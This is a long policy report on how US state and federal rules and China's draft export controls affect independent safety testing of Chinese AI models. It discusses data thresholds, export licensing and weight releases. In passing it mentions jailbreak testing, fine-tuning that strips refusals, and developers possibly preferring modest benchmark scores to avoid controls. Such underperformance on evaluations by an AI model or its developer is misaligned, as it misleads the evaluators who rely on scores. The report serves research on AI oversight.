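No court appears to have ruled on a professor's right to test a banned AI model, but a Texas lawsuit over TikTok raised a similar question. On July 13, 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sued Governor Greg Abbott and other officials on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and other researchers. According to the institute's case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*, the suit challenged the state's TikTok ban only as it applied to faculty at public universities.

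The court's opinion in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*, reproduced on FindLaw, describes how the University of North Texas removed TikTok from its devices, blocked the app's servers and prohibited faculty from using it on university equipment "for any reason". The coalition said this kept its members from doing research on TikTok, made it hard to supervise students' work and review other researchers' studies, and left them hardly able to use the app in class. It asked for its members to be exempt until Texas gave them an adequate way to study and teach with TikTok.

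The two sides disagreed about which constitutional test applied. The coalition treated the ban as a restriction on the speech of public employees. Under that approach, the government may restrict what employees say as citizens on matters of public concern only as much as it must to operate efficiently. The coalition also argued that the Constitution gives academic freedom special weight and that the fears about TikTok's data were speculative.

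Texas argued that it was only controlling its own equipment. It called its devices and networks a "nonpublic forum", meaning government property that is not open for public expression. A restriction there is allowed if it is reasonable and does not target a viewpoint. Texas said its restriction was reasonable because the Chinese government might obtain sensitive data from TikTok users.

Judge Robert Pitman ruled for Texas on December 11, 2023. The coalition had already agreed to drop Abbott from the case. Pitman dismissed the other state-level officials because each agency enforces its own policy, which left only UNT's chancellor and regents as defendants. He accepted that the ban had harmed the coalition's members and kept some faculty from using state equipment to research TikTok. But he agreed with Texas about which legal test applied. He compared the university's devices to a school's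 internal mail system, which the Supreme Court had treated as a nonpublic forum.

Pitman upheld the ban. He found that it did not target a viewpoint, because it applied to all state employees, and that it was reasonable, because Texas had cited concerns about data and faculty could still use TikTok on their own devices and networks. Texas didn't have to prove that harm had occurred or choose the best rule. Pitman distinguished the case from Montana's ban on TikTok for everyone in the state, which another federal judge had blocked eleven days earlier. The coalition objected that Texas banned no other social media app, but Pitman counted this in the state's favor, as a sign that the ban was narrow.

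Pitman probably made the personal-device option sound easier than it was. He wrote that professors could use TikTok on devices that didn't connect to state networks, but the state's policy also barred the app on devices they used for work email, so many would have needed a second phone.

Jameel Jaffer, who argued the case for the coalition, called the ruling "disappointing" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Texas TikTok Ban*. Pitman dismissed the claims without prejudice, which allows the coalition to sue again. The coalition apparently did not appeal, since the institute now lists the case as concluded and shows only trial court filings.

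### What the ruling means for AI testers

Much of Pitman's reasoning would apply to a ban on Qwen or DeepSeek. A state laptop belongs to the state whatever software it runs, and a ban that covers all employees is as neutral for AI as it is for TikTok. The argument about data may even be stronger, since a tester sends a laboratory's private questions to the company's servers, while a TikTok researcher may only watch videos.

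The argument about personal devices is weaker for AI. A professor can send requests to a closed model from a home laptop, but may have to pay for the account and accept the contract personally. An open-weight model as large as Kimi K3 won't run on a laptop, and few professors could afford to rent the hardware themselves. A ban on using the university's cluster could end the project, whereas the TikTok researchers could have continued with a second phone. As with the DHS order, the data argument is weak when the weights are on an offline computer, but Texas's ban might still pass such a lenient test.

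Pitman approved a restriction on one app, but the Texas list now covers nearly the whole Chinese AI industry. Texas would defend the expansion by saying that it added the 2026 names after a threat assessment. It could also point to exceptions like Texas A&M's. A researcher who had never applied for an exception would struggle to show that the ban had stopped their work. But a ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts, so a professor in another state could still win on similar facts.

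### Exceptions in other states

Florida, Kansas and Virginia also restrict Chinese AI, but none of their exceptions mentions AI research.

| State | What it restricts | Words a tester would have to rely on | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Internet applications on a state list, including DeepSeek | "the state interest furthered by the activity" | Department of Management Services |
| Kansas | DeepSeek and any AI model controlled by China or five other countries | "law enforcement activities or cybersecurity investigations" | Not specified |
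| Virginia | DeepSeek's applications | "public safety purposes" | Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security |

Florida's rule is probably the easiest for a tester to work with. The Florida Statutes' *Use of applications from foreign countries of concern prohibited* (2024) covers universities but lets them request a waiver of up to a year, which may be extended. The request must give the number of devices and explain how the university will keep the activity away from state systems. A safety test could plausibly serve a state interest. The law covers only an "Internet application", so a university could argue that it doesn't need a waiver to run model weights offline.

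The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) is more restrictive for testers. Its exemption for cybersecurity investigations might cover a test of whether a model will write malware, but it would not cover a test about pathogens. The law names DeepSeek and covers other companies' models only if China controls them "directly or indirectly". It is unclear whether this includes models from private companies like Alibaba.

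The Governor of Virginia's order *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) gives as one of its reasons safety tests by Cisco, the American network company, in which DeepSeek's model failed to block any of the harmful prompts. The ban makes it harder for Virginia's public universities to check whether later models do better. George Mason University, for example, forbids students and staff to use DeepSeek on its networks, even on their own devices. It allows personal use on other networks, but that exception is unlikely to cover a university safety test.

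A bill from the Georgia General Assembly restricts foreign-controlled social media on state equipment but exempts "cybersecurity research and development", which comes closer to describing what testers do. Similar wording in an AI ban would protect tests of hacking skills, though perhaps not tests of biology or censorship.

Louisiana has no research exception, but a tester may not need one. The Governor of Louisiana's *Amended State Government's Use of AI* (2025) says in its introduction that programs like DeepSeek "have no place in our universities", but its binding part doesn't ban DeepSeek by name. It requires state agencies to get approval from the state's chief information officer, or in some cases the agency's head, before using any AI. The introduction also says that DeepSeek spreads Chinese propaganda. If an official refused a researcher approval for that reason, the researcher could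 argue that the state was targeting a viewpoint. That argument was much harder to make against Texas's TikTok ban.

### Research that a ban affected

Conditions on research funding can have much the same effect as a state ban. Idaho had no state ban on DeepSeek in August 2025, and the University of Idaho had allowed its use in "specific research contexts" that the university's security office approved. On August 7 the university blocked DeepSeek's website and app on its computers and networks, according to The Argonaut's *University of Idaho bans DeepSeek on campus* (2025). Dan Ewart, the chief information officer, said the university had to follow the Energy Department's rules to remain eligible for research money. A private university that wants the same money may well face the same rules.

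Ewart said that several employees had used DeepSeek's models before the block, and that the university would consider exceptions case by case. The Argonaut and the Texas universities' notices don't mention any specific project that stopped, moved or received an exception. The bans may have affected safety tests, but this evidence can't show how many.

### Bans in other countries

Canada, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan have also restricted DeepSeek on government equipment, according to an Alabama Attorney General's Office statement about a letter urging Congress to do the same. Such bans may cover public universities, depending on whether the country treats them as part of the government, as Texas does.

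These bans don't bind UK AISI, because Australia and Taiwan can't set rules for computers in London. A foreign ban could still affect it if it ran a joint test on a partner government's machines. British rules apply to UK AISI, but they evidently didn't stop it from testing Kimi K3 within a week of the model's release.

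## The US Justice Department's data rule and other limits on private testers

A private American nonprofit with no government contract can usually run any Chinese model on its own computers, because the bans on federal and state equipment don't cover it. But a Justice Department rule restricts sending large collections of Americans' personal data to a Chinese developer, and export law restricts sending some technical information. Neither is likely to stop a tester from sending 500 ordinary harmful requests to Qwen4-Max, but a test built from patients' records or unpublished laboratory methods could break the law.

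### Which companies the data rule covers

The data rule is Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It took effect on April 8, 2025, and some compliance duties followed that October. eCFR's *Title 28* still listed the rule in July 2026. On its program page, *Data Security*, the Department of Justice calls the restrictions "what are effectively export controls". It worries that hostile governments could use Americans' data for espionage, surveillance or developing AI.

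The rule limits deals that give data to a "country of concern" or a "covered person". The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule's full text, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Department of Justice, 2025), defines covered persons to include foreign companies that are based in one of these countries, organized under its laws, or at least half owned by covered persons. The definition also includes foreigners who live mainly in these countries or work for a covered company.

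The Justice Department's rule clearly covers DeepSeek and Moonshot because they are based in China. It presumably also covers BytePlus because it is a ByteDance subsidiary. BytePlus's servers in Malaysia make no difference, since the rule depends on who can access the data.

Alibaba is a harder case because it contracts with American customers through a US subsidiary. The rule treats a company organized only under American law as a US person, even if its parent is Chinese, and generally doesn't restrict deals between US persons. But Qwen Cloud's terms let affiliates in other countries process what customers send. A tester who knew this and sent restricted data might be accused of helping to cause a violation, which the rule also forbids, so treating Alibaba like DeepSeek is safer.

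### How much data is too much

For most kinds of data, the rule applies only above a threshold number of "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents, refugees and anyone in the United States.

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data, including genetic test results | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
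| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voiceprints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 meters | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a collection mixes several kinds of data, the lowest applicable threshold counts. The total covers everything one US person has shared with the same foreign recipient over 12 months. A laboratory that sends DeepSeek 6,000 patients' records in March and 6,000 other patients' records in November has therefore passed the threshold for health data.

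The rule covers "government-related data" in any quantity. This includes precise locations within listed sensitive areas, and any sensitive personal data that one of the parties markets as belonging to current or recent government staff, including the military. A laboratory that promoted its test set as "records of serving soldiers" could break the rule even if the set covered only a few patients.

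The rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual and data that is lawfully public, for example in an open-access repository. A hospital dataset that researchers must apply to use probably doesn't count as public.

### Whether an API contract is a vendor agreement

The rule covers four kinds of deal. It prohibits data brokerage, meaning the sale or licensing of data, if the recipient is a covered person and the data exceeds a threshold. It restricts vendor, employment and investment agreements, allowing them only if the American side meets security requirements. It also prohibits any deal that gives a covered person bulk genomic or other molecular data.

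A paid API contract is almost certainly a vendor agreement, which the Department of Justice defines as an arrangement in which someone provides goods or services, "including cloud-computing services", for payment or other consideration. A hosted model is such a service, and the tester pays for it by the token. The accompanying examples include data storage, IT support and app development, but not AI APIs, so this conclusion is based on the wording of the definition.

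Whether the rule covers the use of a free chatbot is less certain. The user pays nothing, but the developer may receive the right to train on what the user types, and the Justice Department could regard that right as "other consideration".

A vendor agreement with a Chinese company does not in itself break the rule. In one of the department's examples, an American company's branch in a country of concern hires a local cleaning firm. The contract is a vendor agreement, but the rule doesn't restrict it because the cleaners get no access to the company's data. Similarly, a laboratory may buy any amount of access to DeepSeek's API if its prompts contain no restricted data.

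Giving a developer the test set would be riskier. If a laboratory let a Chinese company keep a benchmark of patient records in return for free API credits, the deal would look like licensing the data. If the number of records exceeded the rule's threshold, that would be prohibited data brokerage.

### A test built from medical records

Suppose a nonprofit wants to know whether DeepSeek's hosted model gives dangerous advice about drug doses. A partner hospital supplies real records, and each prompt contains one patient's history and a question about treatment.

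With 500 patients, the test is below the threshold of 10,000 for health data, so the rule doesn't restrict it. Trying each record in 20 phrasings makes 10,000 requests, but they still concern only 500 people. The nonprofit would still need to comply with health privacy law and its agreement with the hospital. It should also check whether the records contain genetic test results. If they all do, the set contains genomic data on 500 people, five times the threshold of 100 for that kind of data, and the rule prohibits sending it to DeepSeek.

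If the records cover 12,000 patients and include no genetic data, the API contract becomes a restricted transaction. The nonprofit must meet security requirements written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which are meant to keep covered persons from seeing data they could link to an individual. DeepSeek's model has to read a record to answer a question about it, so the nonprofit can't just withhold or encrypt the data. In its FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025), the Department of Justice acknowledges that the requirements may effectively prohibit a service that can't work without identifiable data. The department expects such cases to be rare, but a hosted model that reads medical records could well be one.

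Patient records count towards the rule's thresholds even if they are de-identified, pseudonymized or encrypted, because the department thinks a hostile government could combine large datasets to identify people. This may surprise medical researchers, since American health privacy law largely stops applying once a record has been properly de-identified.

De-identification can still make the test legal, because CISA's requirements allow masking that prevents re-identification with commonly available technology. The nonprofit would also need to have a written compliance program, get an independent audit for each year in which it sends such data, and keep records for ten years. For a small organization, the audit could easily cost more than the test.

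Synthetic records avoid most of this. If doctors invent 12,000 patients, the records don't relate to any individual, so the thresholds probably don't apply. This is less clear if software trained on real records generates the synthetic ones, since it may reproduce some of the originals. The rule gives a similar example, in which an American company sells its Chinese parent company access to a chatbot trained on Americans' health data. The sale is prohibited data brokerage if the American company knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce that data. By the same reasoning, synthetic records that reveal real patients could count as real data.

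Synthetic patient records also make a somewhat weaker test. Real records contain abbreviations, contradictions and missing results, so a model that handles tidy synthetic records may still make dangerous mistakes with real ones. As a compromise, a tester could use 500 real records and several thousand synthetic ones, and check whether the model's error rate is similar on both.

The rule doesn't apply if the nonprofit runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, because DeepSeek then gets no access to the 12,000 real records.

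### Exemptions and penalties

The rule exempts the official business of the US government, including work by its contractors and grantees. CAISI could therefore send patient records to a Chinese API without breaking this rule, though the DHS order would still stop it from using DeepSeek's API. A nonprofit with a federal grant is exempt only if the grant directs or authorizes the data transfer. According to the Department of Justice, a grant that pays only for laboratory equipment would not qualify.

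The rule has no general exemption for research that lacks federal funding. But it covers only commercial deals, so an unpaid collaboration with a Chinese university is usually outside it. An American laboratory might therefore be allowed to share records with Chinese co-authors without payment, but not to send the same records to a Chinese API that it pays for.

A laboratory can apply for a license to do something the rule forbids. The department aims to decide within 45 days, but it starts from a presumption of denial and looks for reasons to make an exception, such as an emergency or an imminent threat to public safety. A routine safety test would probably not meet that standard.

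The maximum civil penalty in 2025 was the greater of $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, and the department adjusts the dollar figure each year. At the V4 Pro prices of May 2026, 12,000 short requests would cost about $46, so the dollar figure would set the maximum. Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. An honest mistake may not lead to a penalty, because the rule applies only to people who knew or reasonably should have known what they were doing. The Department of Justice considers the violator's sophistication, so ignorance is a poor defense for a professional testing laboratory.

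A separate 2024 law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, applies only to data brokers, but it covers more kinds of data, including private communications. An ordinary tester is not a data broker, but a company that sells benchmarks compiled from other people's chat logs might be.

### When a prompt is an export

The data rule protects information about people. Technical information comes under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. A test may have to satisfy both, and a Justice Department license does not replace one from Commerce.

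The export regulations control goods and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending technology abroad by any means is an export, whether it is in an email or in a prompt sent from Boston to a server in Hangzhou. Using a server in Virginia doesn't remove the risk, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The regulations make an exception for some data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but an AI service has to decrypt a prompt before its model can answer it.

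Most test questions contain no controlled technology. The regulations don't cover published information, and a question usually contains much less technical information than its answer. For example, asking how to make a virus spread more easily doesn't tell the developer how to do it.

The risk comes from tests that supply expert material and ask the model to improve it. In biology, a tester might paste in an unpublished method for producing a pathogen on the government's control list and ask why it keeps failing. In cybersecurity, a tester might supply unpublished techniques for building software that breaks into computers undetected. Sending either prompt could require a license. The regulations include exceptions for security researchers who report flaws or respond to attacks, but some of these are narrower for recipients in China. Sending exploit techniques to a model to see what it does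 with them does not clearly count as either activity.

Export rules also depend on who receives the technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American technology. Sending a listed company even ordinary unpublished technology can require a license, when the same technology could otherwise go to China without one. A tester should check whether Z.ai is still listed before sending its API any unpublished technical material. Questions containing only public information would still fall outside the regulations.

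The exclusion for published information makes good testing harder, because the questions that laboratories keep secret are the ones that may need a license. Publishing them would solve the legal problem but spoil the test, and publishing a dangerous method for this reason would be irresponsible. It is better to remove the controlled details from the prompt, or to run the test on downloaded weights within the United States with only staff who are allowed to see the material.

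### The Pentagon's list and defense contractors

Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to name "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The June 2026 list included Alibaba and Baidu but not DeepSeek. The Pentagon must update the list at least once a year through 2030, and companies may ask it to reconsider, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *Pentagon Flags Qihoo 360 and UAV Firms as China Military Ties* (2026).

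DHS signed its order against DeepSeek only weeks after the list came out, so DeepSeek's absence from the list does not mean that the government trusts it more than Alibaba. The list and the order have different legal tests and bind different people.

The 1260H list does not bar private Americans from doing business with the companies on it. A nonprofit with no defense contract can open a Qwen Cloud account, pay Alibaba and publish its test results. The listing may still deter a cautious university or donor, and a bank or insurer might ask about the payments.

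The legal consequences mainly affect the Pentagon's own purchases. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 bars the Pentagon from signing new contracts with listed companies starting June 30, 2026. Starting June 30, 2027, it also bars the Pentagon from buying their products and services through other suppliers, except for components. These provisions apparently contain no exception for testing, but the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers.

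If the Pentagon hired an American company to test Qwen4-Max in late 2027, the company would deliver only a report, but it would have to pay for Alibaba's API to run the tests. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would then be buying Alibaba's service indirectly, so the company should ask the contracting officer before it starts.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 30 days to start removing DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The act apparently also covers AI from other companies based in China. Contractors may not use this AI in their work for the Pentagon. Congress seems to have anticipated testing, because the act allows case-by-case waivers for purposes that include research and evaluation. A contractor would need a Pentagon waiver before using DeepSeek in a test that the Pentagon had ordered.

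Neither act appears to stop a contractor from testing Chinese models for its own purposes, with its own money and on separate machines. Large contractors may still ban the models company-wide, because a single rule is easier to enforce than one that varies by project.

### What a private tester can still send

These American laws still allow a private American laboratory to send the ordinary version of the 500-request test to Alibaba or DeepSeek. Requests for a phishing email, a bomb recipe or advice on poisoning someone contain no bulk personal data, and no controlled technology if the tester writes them in general terms or takes them from public sources. The developers' own terms are more likely to cause problems for the tester.

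| What the tester sends to a Chinese API | Position under US law |
|---|---|
| Public or newly written harmful questions | Generally lawful |
| Records of invented patients | Generally lawful, if they don't reveal real ones |
| Health records of 500 Americans, without genetic data | Below the data rule's threshold; health privacy law still applies |
| Health records of 12,000 Americans, even without names | Restricted; may be impossible without a license |
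| Genetic test results of 500 Americans | Prohibited without a license or exemption |
| Unpublished methods for making a controlled item | May need an export license |

Legal uncertainty may stop tests that the law allows. A nonprofit without its own lawyers would have to work out whether Alibaba's American subsidiary is a covered person, whether the nonprofit's test data is synthetic enough to fall outside the rule, and whether a cybersecurity question reveals controlled technology. A wrong answer could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars on a test that may cost only a few dollars to run, so a director could reasonably decide to test an American model instead.

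The government could also interpret the existing rules more broadly. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that policymakers can use existing law to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese AI laboratories. Test questions with expert answers look much like training data, so a measure aimed at these sales might also affect testers unless it exempted them.

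A laboratory that is unsure about the data rule can ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion. The request must describe a real transaction and name the parties. The department tries to reply within 30 days of receiving all the information it needs. Only the laboratory that asked may rely on the opinion, but the department can publish it. A published opinion on an ordinary API test would give other laboratories a much better idea of how the department interprets the rule.

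## China's draft export controls of October 2026: services allowed, weights restricted

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on the weights of the country's most advanced AI models. These could soon limit what testers abroad can download, in addition to the American limits on what a tester may send to China. Under the draft, foreigners could still use the models through apps and APIs, so a tester could send the 500 harmful requests. But developers would need a license to release the weights abroad, and without one, a model would stay closed.

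The plan first became public in July. Reuters reported that month that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The talks included unreleased models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the talks began in June and concerned both open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and nothing was settled.

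Press reports differed on whether foreigners might lose the hosted services too. The Reuters report's phrase "restricting overseas access" could have meant closing the API to foreigners. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, describes a narrower plan that the commerce ministry was considering. It would limit downloads of weights and transfers of training data but still let overseas customers use the models. The ministry also wanted to prevent Western buyers from acquiring China's leading start-ups. The October draft is much closer to the narrower plan.

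Chinese AI companies had reason to object, since free downloads had helped them win users abroad. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls. On the Trivium China Podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer discussed how Beijing was trying to keep Chinese models competitive while limiting security risks and retaining control over them.

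### Announcement No. 48

The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published the draft on October 16 in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine.

The catalogue has two parts, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains in its introduction to the previous version. Prohibited technologies may not leave China under any circumstances, while restricted ones may leave with government approval. The draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited part and 26 to the restricted part, according to a commerce ministry statement that 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints in full.

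| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Those trained on China's "core data" | Those trained on "important data", and those that meet numerical thresholds |
| Agents | High-performing agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work | Other agents above a certain level of performance |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

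"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's Data Security Law, and core data is the more sensitive. The draft's rules on these two categories apply to models of any size, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation of the draft by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Outsiders usually can't tell what data a developer used, so foreign testers would have little warning that a small model would stay closed.

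Since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, although the proposed bans and restrictions are not yet in force. The duty to register applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports already under way. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

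The form seems designed for a sale to one customer, since it asks for the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. A developer that puts weights online for anyone to download can't name the recipients, and the price is zero. DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently found a way to fill it in. 玉渊谭天 reported on October 22 that both had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, but it did not name the models.

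Some English-language reports made this sound like government approval. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, described the companies as cleared, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) called the registration an approval. The announcement only requires companies to file information and mentions no decision by the ministry. A developer would probably still reconsider a release if an official objected.

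The public could comment on the draft until November 15. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The previous revision took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to a final catalogue that July. At that pace, the new rules would come out around April 2027. The registration duty lasts until the new rules take effect.

### Applying the thresholds to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

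The account 玉渊谭天 gives three of the draft's numerical thresholds as examples: more than 10^26 operations of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train the model), more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the top ten in the world. It doesn't explain how they combine. They make most sense as alternatives, so that a model meeting any one of them would be restricted.

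| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Probably not | Probably not |
| More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes, 2.8 trillion | No, reportedly 1.6 trillion |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | Depends on the ranking |
| Weights already public before the draft | Yes, since July 2026 | Yes, since spring 2026 |

Kimi K3 is well over the size threshold. *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), from People's Daily Online (人民网), called it the world's largest open model when it came out. Moonshot would have needed a license to publish K3's weights if it had finished the model under the proposed rules.

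The compute threshold is harder to reach. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. Large Chinese models generally use only a small share of their parameters for each token. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, used about 32 billion out of a trillion. If K3 uses 100 billion and Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens, its training took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. Both inputs are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for K3 to reach the threshold. The draft would therefore restrict few Chinese models or none if a model had to meet all the thresholds, which is a good reason to read them as alternatives.

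DeepSeek V4 Pro would fall outside the size test and probably the compute test, so its status would depend on the top-ten test, the vaguest of the three. Models rank differently on different benchmarks, and 玉渊谭天 doesn't name a ranking. If the ranking counts every version of a model rather than only each company's best one, a few American companies could fill all ten places. A model could also rank eighth when its service opens and fourteenth three months later, so its developer might need a license at first but not later.

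A new model has no independent ranking until someone tests it, and before the weights are released, outside testers have to use the hosted service. Under the top-ten test, their scores could help to show that the model ranks too high for an unrestricted download. A developer that wants to publish its weights might therefore be less willing to help with such tests, or might even prefer a modest score.

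Developers could also design models to stay below the size threshold, for example by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. But models are getting larger, and *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese developers as deepening their push into very large ones. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, so it could raise the thresholds too. If it is slow to do so, a rule aimed at the best models will gradually cover ordinary ones.

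The draft would not affect the copies of K3 and V4 Pro that people have already downloaded. It exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and both models' weights were public months before October. Laboratories could keep testing the models, share copies with one another and repeat old experiments.

This exemption doesn't cover new models, because their weights aren't public until the developer releases them. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, like K3, but Moonshot released its weights in early November, almost three weeks after the registration duty began. The exemption for K3 presumably didn't cover the new weights, so Moonshot probably had to register them. Under the final rules, Moonshot would need a license for such a release.

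### Why the draft leaves out hosted services

Under the commerce ministry's draft, the controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a tester in Toronto sends a request to a server in Beijing, the weights stay in Beijing and only the answer leaves China. The ministry therefore excludes access by API, app, website and online software from the controls. It also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, although their weights do leave China. A tester would learn little about the flagship model from a small one on a phone.

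Excluding services from the controls is consistent with the official concern about "misuse and abuse" of the technology that Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. A criminal can misuse a model through an API, but the developer can close the criminal's account, whereas it can't take back downloaded weights. Beijing also has an economic motive, since an API brings in foreign revenue without giving the technology away. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said that updating the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

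The distinction between a service and an export is less clear for international editions. Alibaba can run Qwen models in Singapore, Frankfurt and Virginia, and BytePlus has servers in Malaysia. Running a model there normally requires copying its weights out of China. In its answers, the ministry says that deploying a restricted model abroad counts as an export, but that a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic license. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the same account in English.

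Alibaba's overseas cloud regions would probably qualify. A developer without its own cloud might have to either apply for an ordinary license to use someone else's servers or serve foreigners from mainland China. If it chose the mainland, testers could still reach the model, but they would have to send their questions to a server under Chinese jurisdiction, which some laboratories' security rules forbid.

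The ministry's exclusion also refers only to restricted models. The ministry does not say in its answers whether a company could offer foreigners API access to a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data. Its reasoning would allow this, since the weights would stay in China. But the government may not want foreigners to query a model whose export it forbids, because a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data.

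The draft allows companies to offer hosted access but does not require them to, so ByteDance could still keep Americans off BytePlus, and Alibaba could still close the account of a tester who used jailbreaks.

### What testers would lose without the weights

Suppose DeepSeek's next flagship model has 3 trillion parameters and the ministry denies a license to export its weights. A private laboratory in Canada could still open an account on DeepSeek's API and count how many of the 500 requests the model refuses. But it couldn't check the service against the official weights, as Agarwal did with K3. It also couldn't measure how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, or keep DeepSeek from seeing its questions.

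But keeping the weights closed would also remove one of the dangers that testers look for, because criminals couldn't fine-tune a model they couldn't download, and DeepSeek could cut them off from the API. For the most dangerous capabilities, this benefit might well outweigh the loss of outside testing. The case would be weaker for a model restricted only because it has more than 2 trillion parameters.

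The rules could also hinder private arrangements between developers and testers. A developer worried about releasing a model too early might lend the weights to UK AISI under a confidentiality agreement. The draft would treat that as an export to Britain, and the automatic license for open-source releases wouldn't apply. The ministry also promises easier licensing for joint research that uses overseas resources, but it isn't clear that a safety test by a foreign government would count. UK AISI might have to wait for the ministry to decide whether to let a foreign government have an unreleased model.

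The same problem could affect companies that host models for customers. Moonshot worked with such companies before it released K3's weights. Giving a restricted model's weights to an American host before their public release would be licensing the technology for use abroad. Moonshot must now register such a transfer and may later need a license for it. Testers who hoped to use an independent host in the first days after a launch might have to use the developer's own servers.

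Testing institutes in member countries of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body China has promoted, may find it easier than UK AISI to obtain Chinese weights. The ministry promises extra help with exports needed for cooperation among members. That cooperation includes building members' AI capabilities, which could plausibly cover training local safety testers on Chinese weights.

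Other barriers would matter more if a model were available only through its API. The US order against DeepSeek already bars CAISI from using the company's API without an exception, and Texas universities need permission to use most Chinese services. If Beijing refused to license the export of a model's weights, these testers could be left with no access to it.

### The case that open releases will continue

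Many people in China think fears that the country will close off access to its AI are exaggerated. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that open-source releases of restricted technology will get automatic licenses, which it describes as allowing exports more or less as soon as the company reports them. If the final rules work that way, a developer would fill in a form and publish its weights the same week, and little would change for testers.

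Events since October mostly support this view. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registered releases within six days of the announcement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which the company had held back because of its hacking ability, also became available for download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It was released although the draft would prohibit exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI for finding vulnerabilities. The ministry either didn't count a general-purpose model as such a tool or didn't use the registration period to stop it. Moonshot and Tencent released the weights of their flagships in November.

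Alibaba is the main exception. It took part in the summer talks, and on November 16, the day after the comment period closed, it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. There is no public evidence that the ministry asked it to withhold them, though the timing is suggestive. Alibaba had withheld the weights of its top models for most of the previous two years and had commercial reasons to do so again. A company that prefers to sell access could also use the new rules as an excuse for withholding weights.

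玉渊谭天 also makes a safety argument for open weights. It says that training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips but testing one costs far less, so many research institutes and governments could examine an open model and reproduce its problems. Because the account is so close to the state, this argument is some evidence that Beijing does not intend to end open releases. The account also says that officials consulted leading companies on the draft and adjusted its technical criteria as the industry developed. Two lawyers who took part told it that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns, and that they were now waiting for clearer instructions on how to comply.

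The releases since October have only tested the registration system, though. An automatic license is easy to get while the government wants to grant it, but officials could still add conditions for one model or company without changing the thresholds. Automatic licensing also doesn't cover prohibited models, so if a future flagship model were trained on core data, its developer couldn't legally publish the weights abroad.

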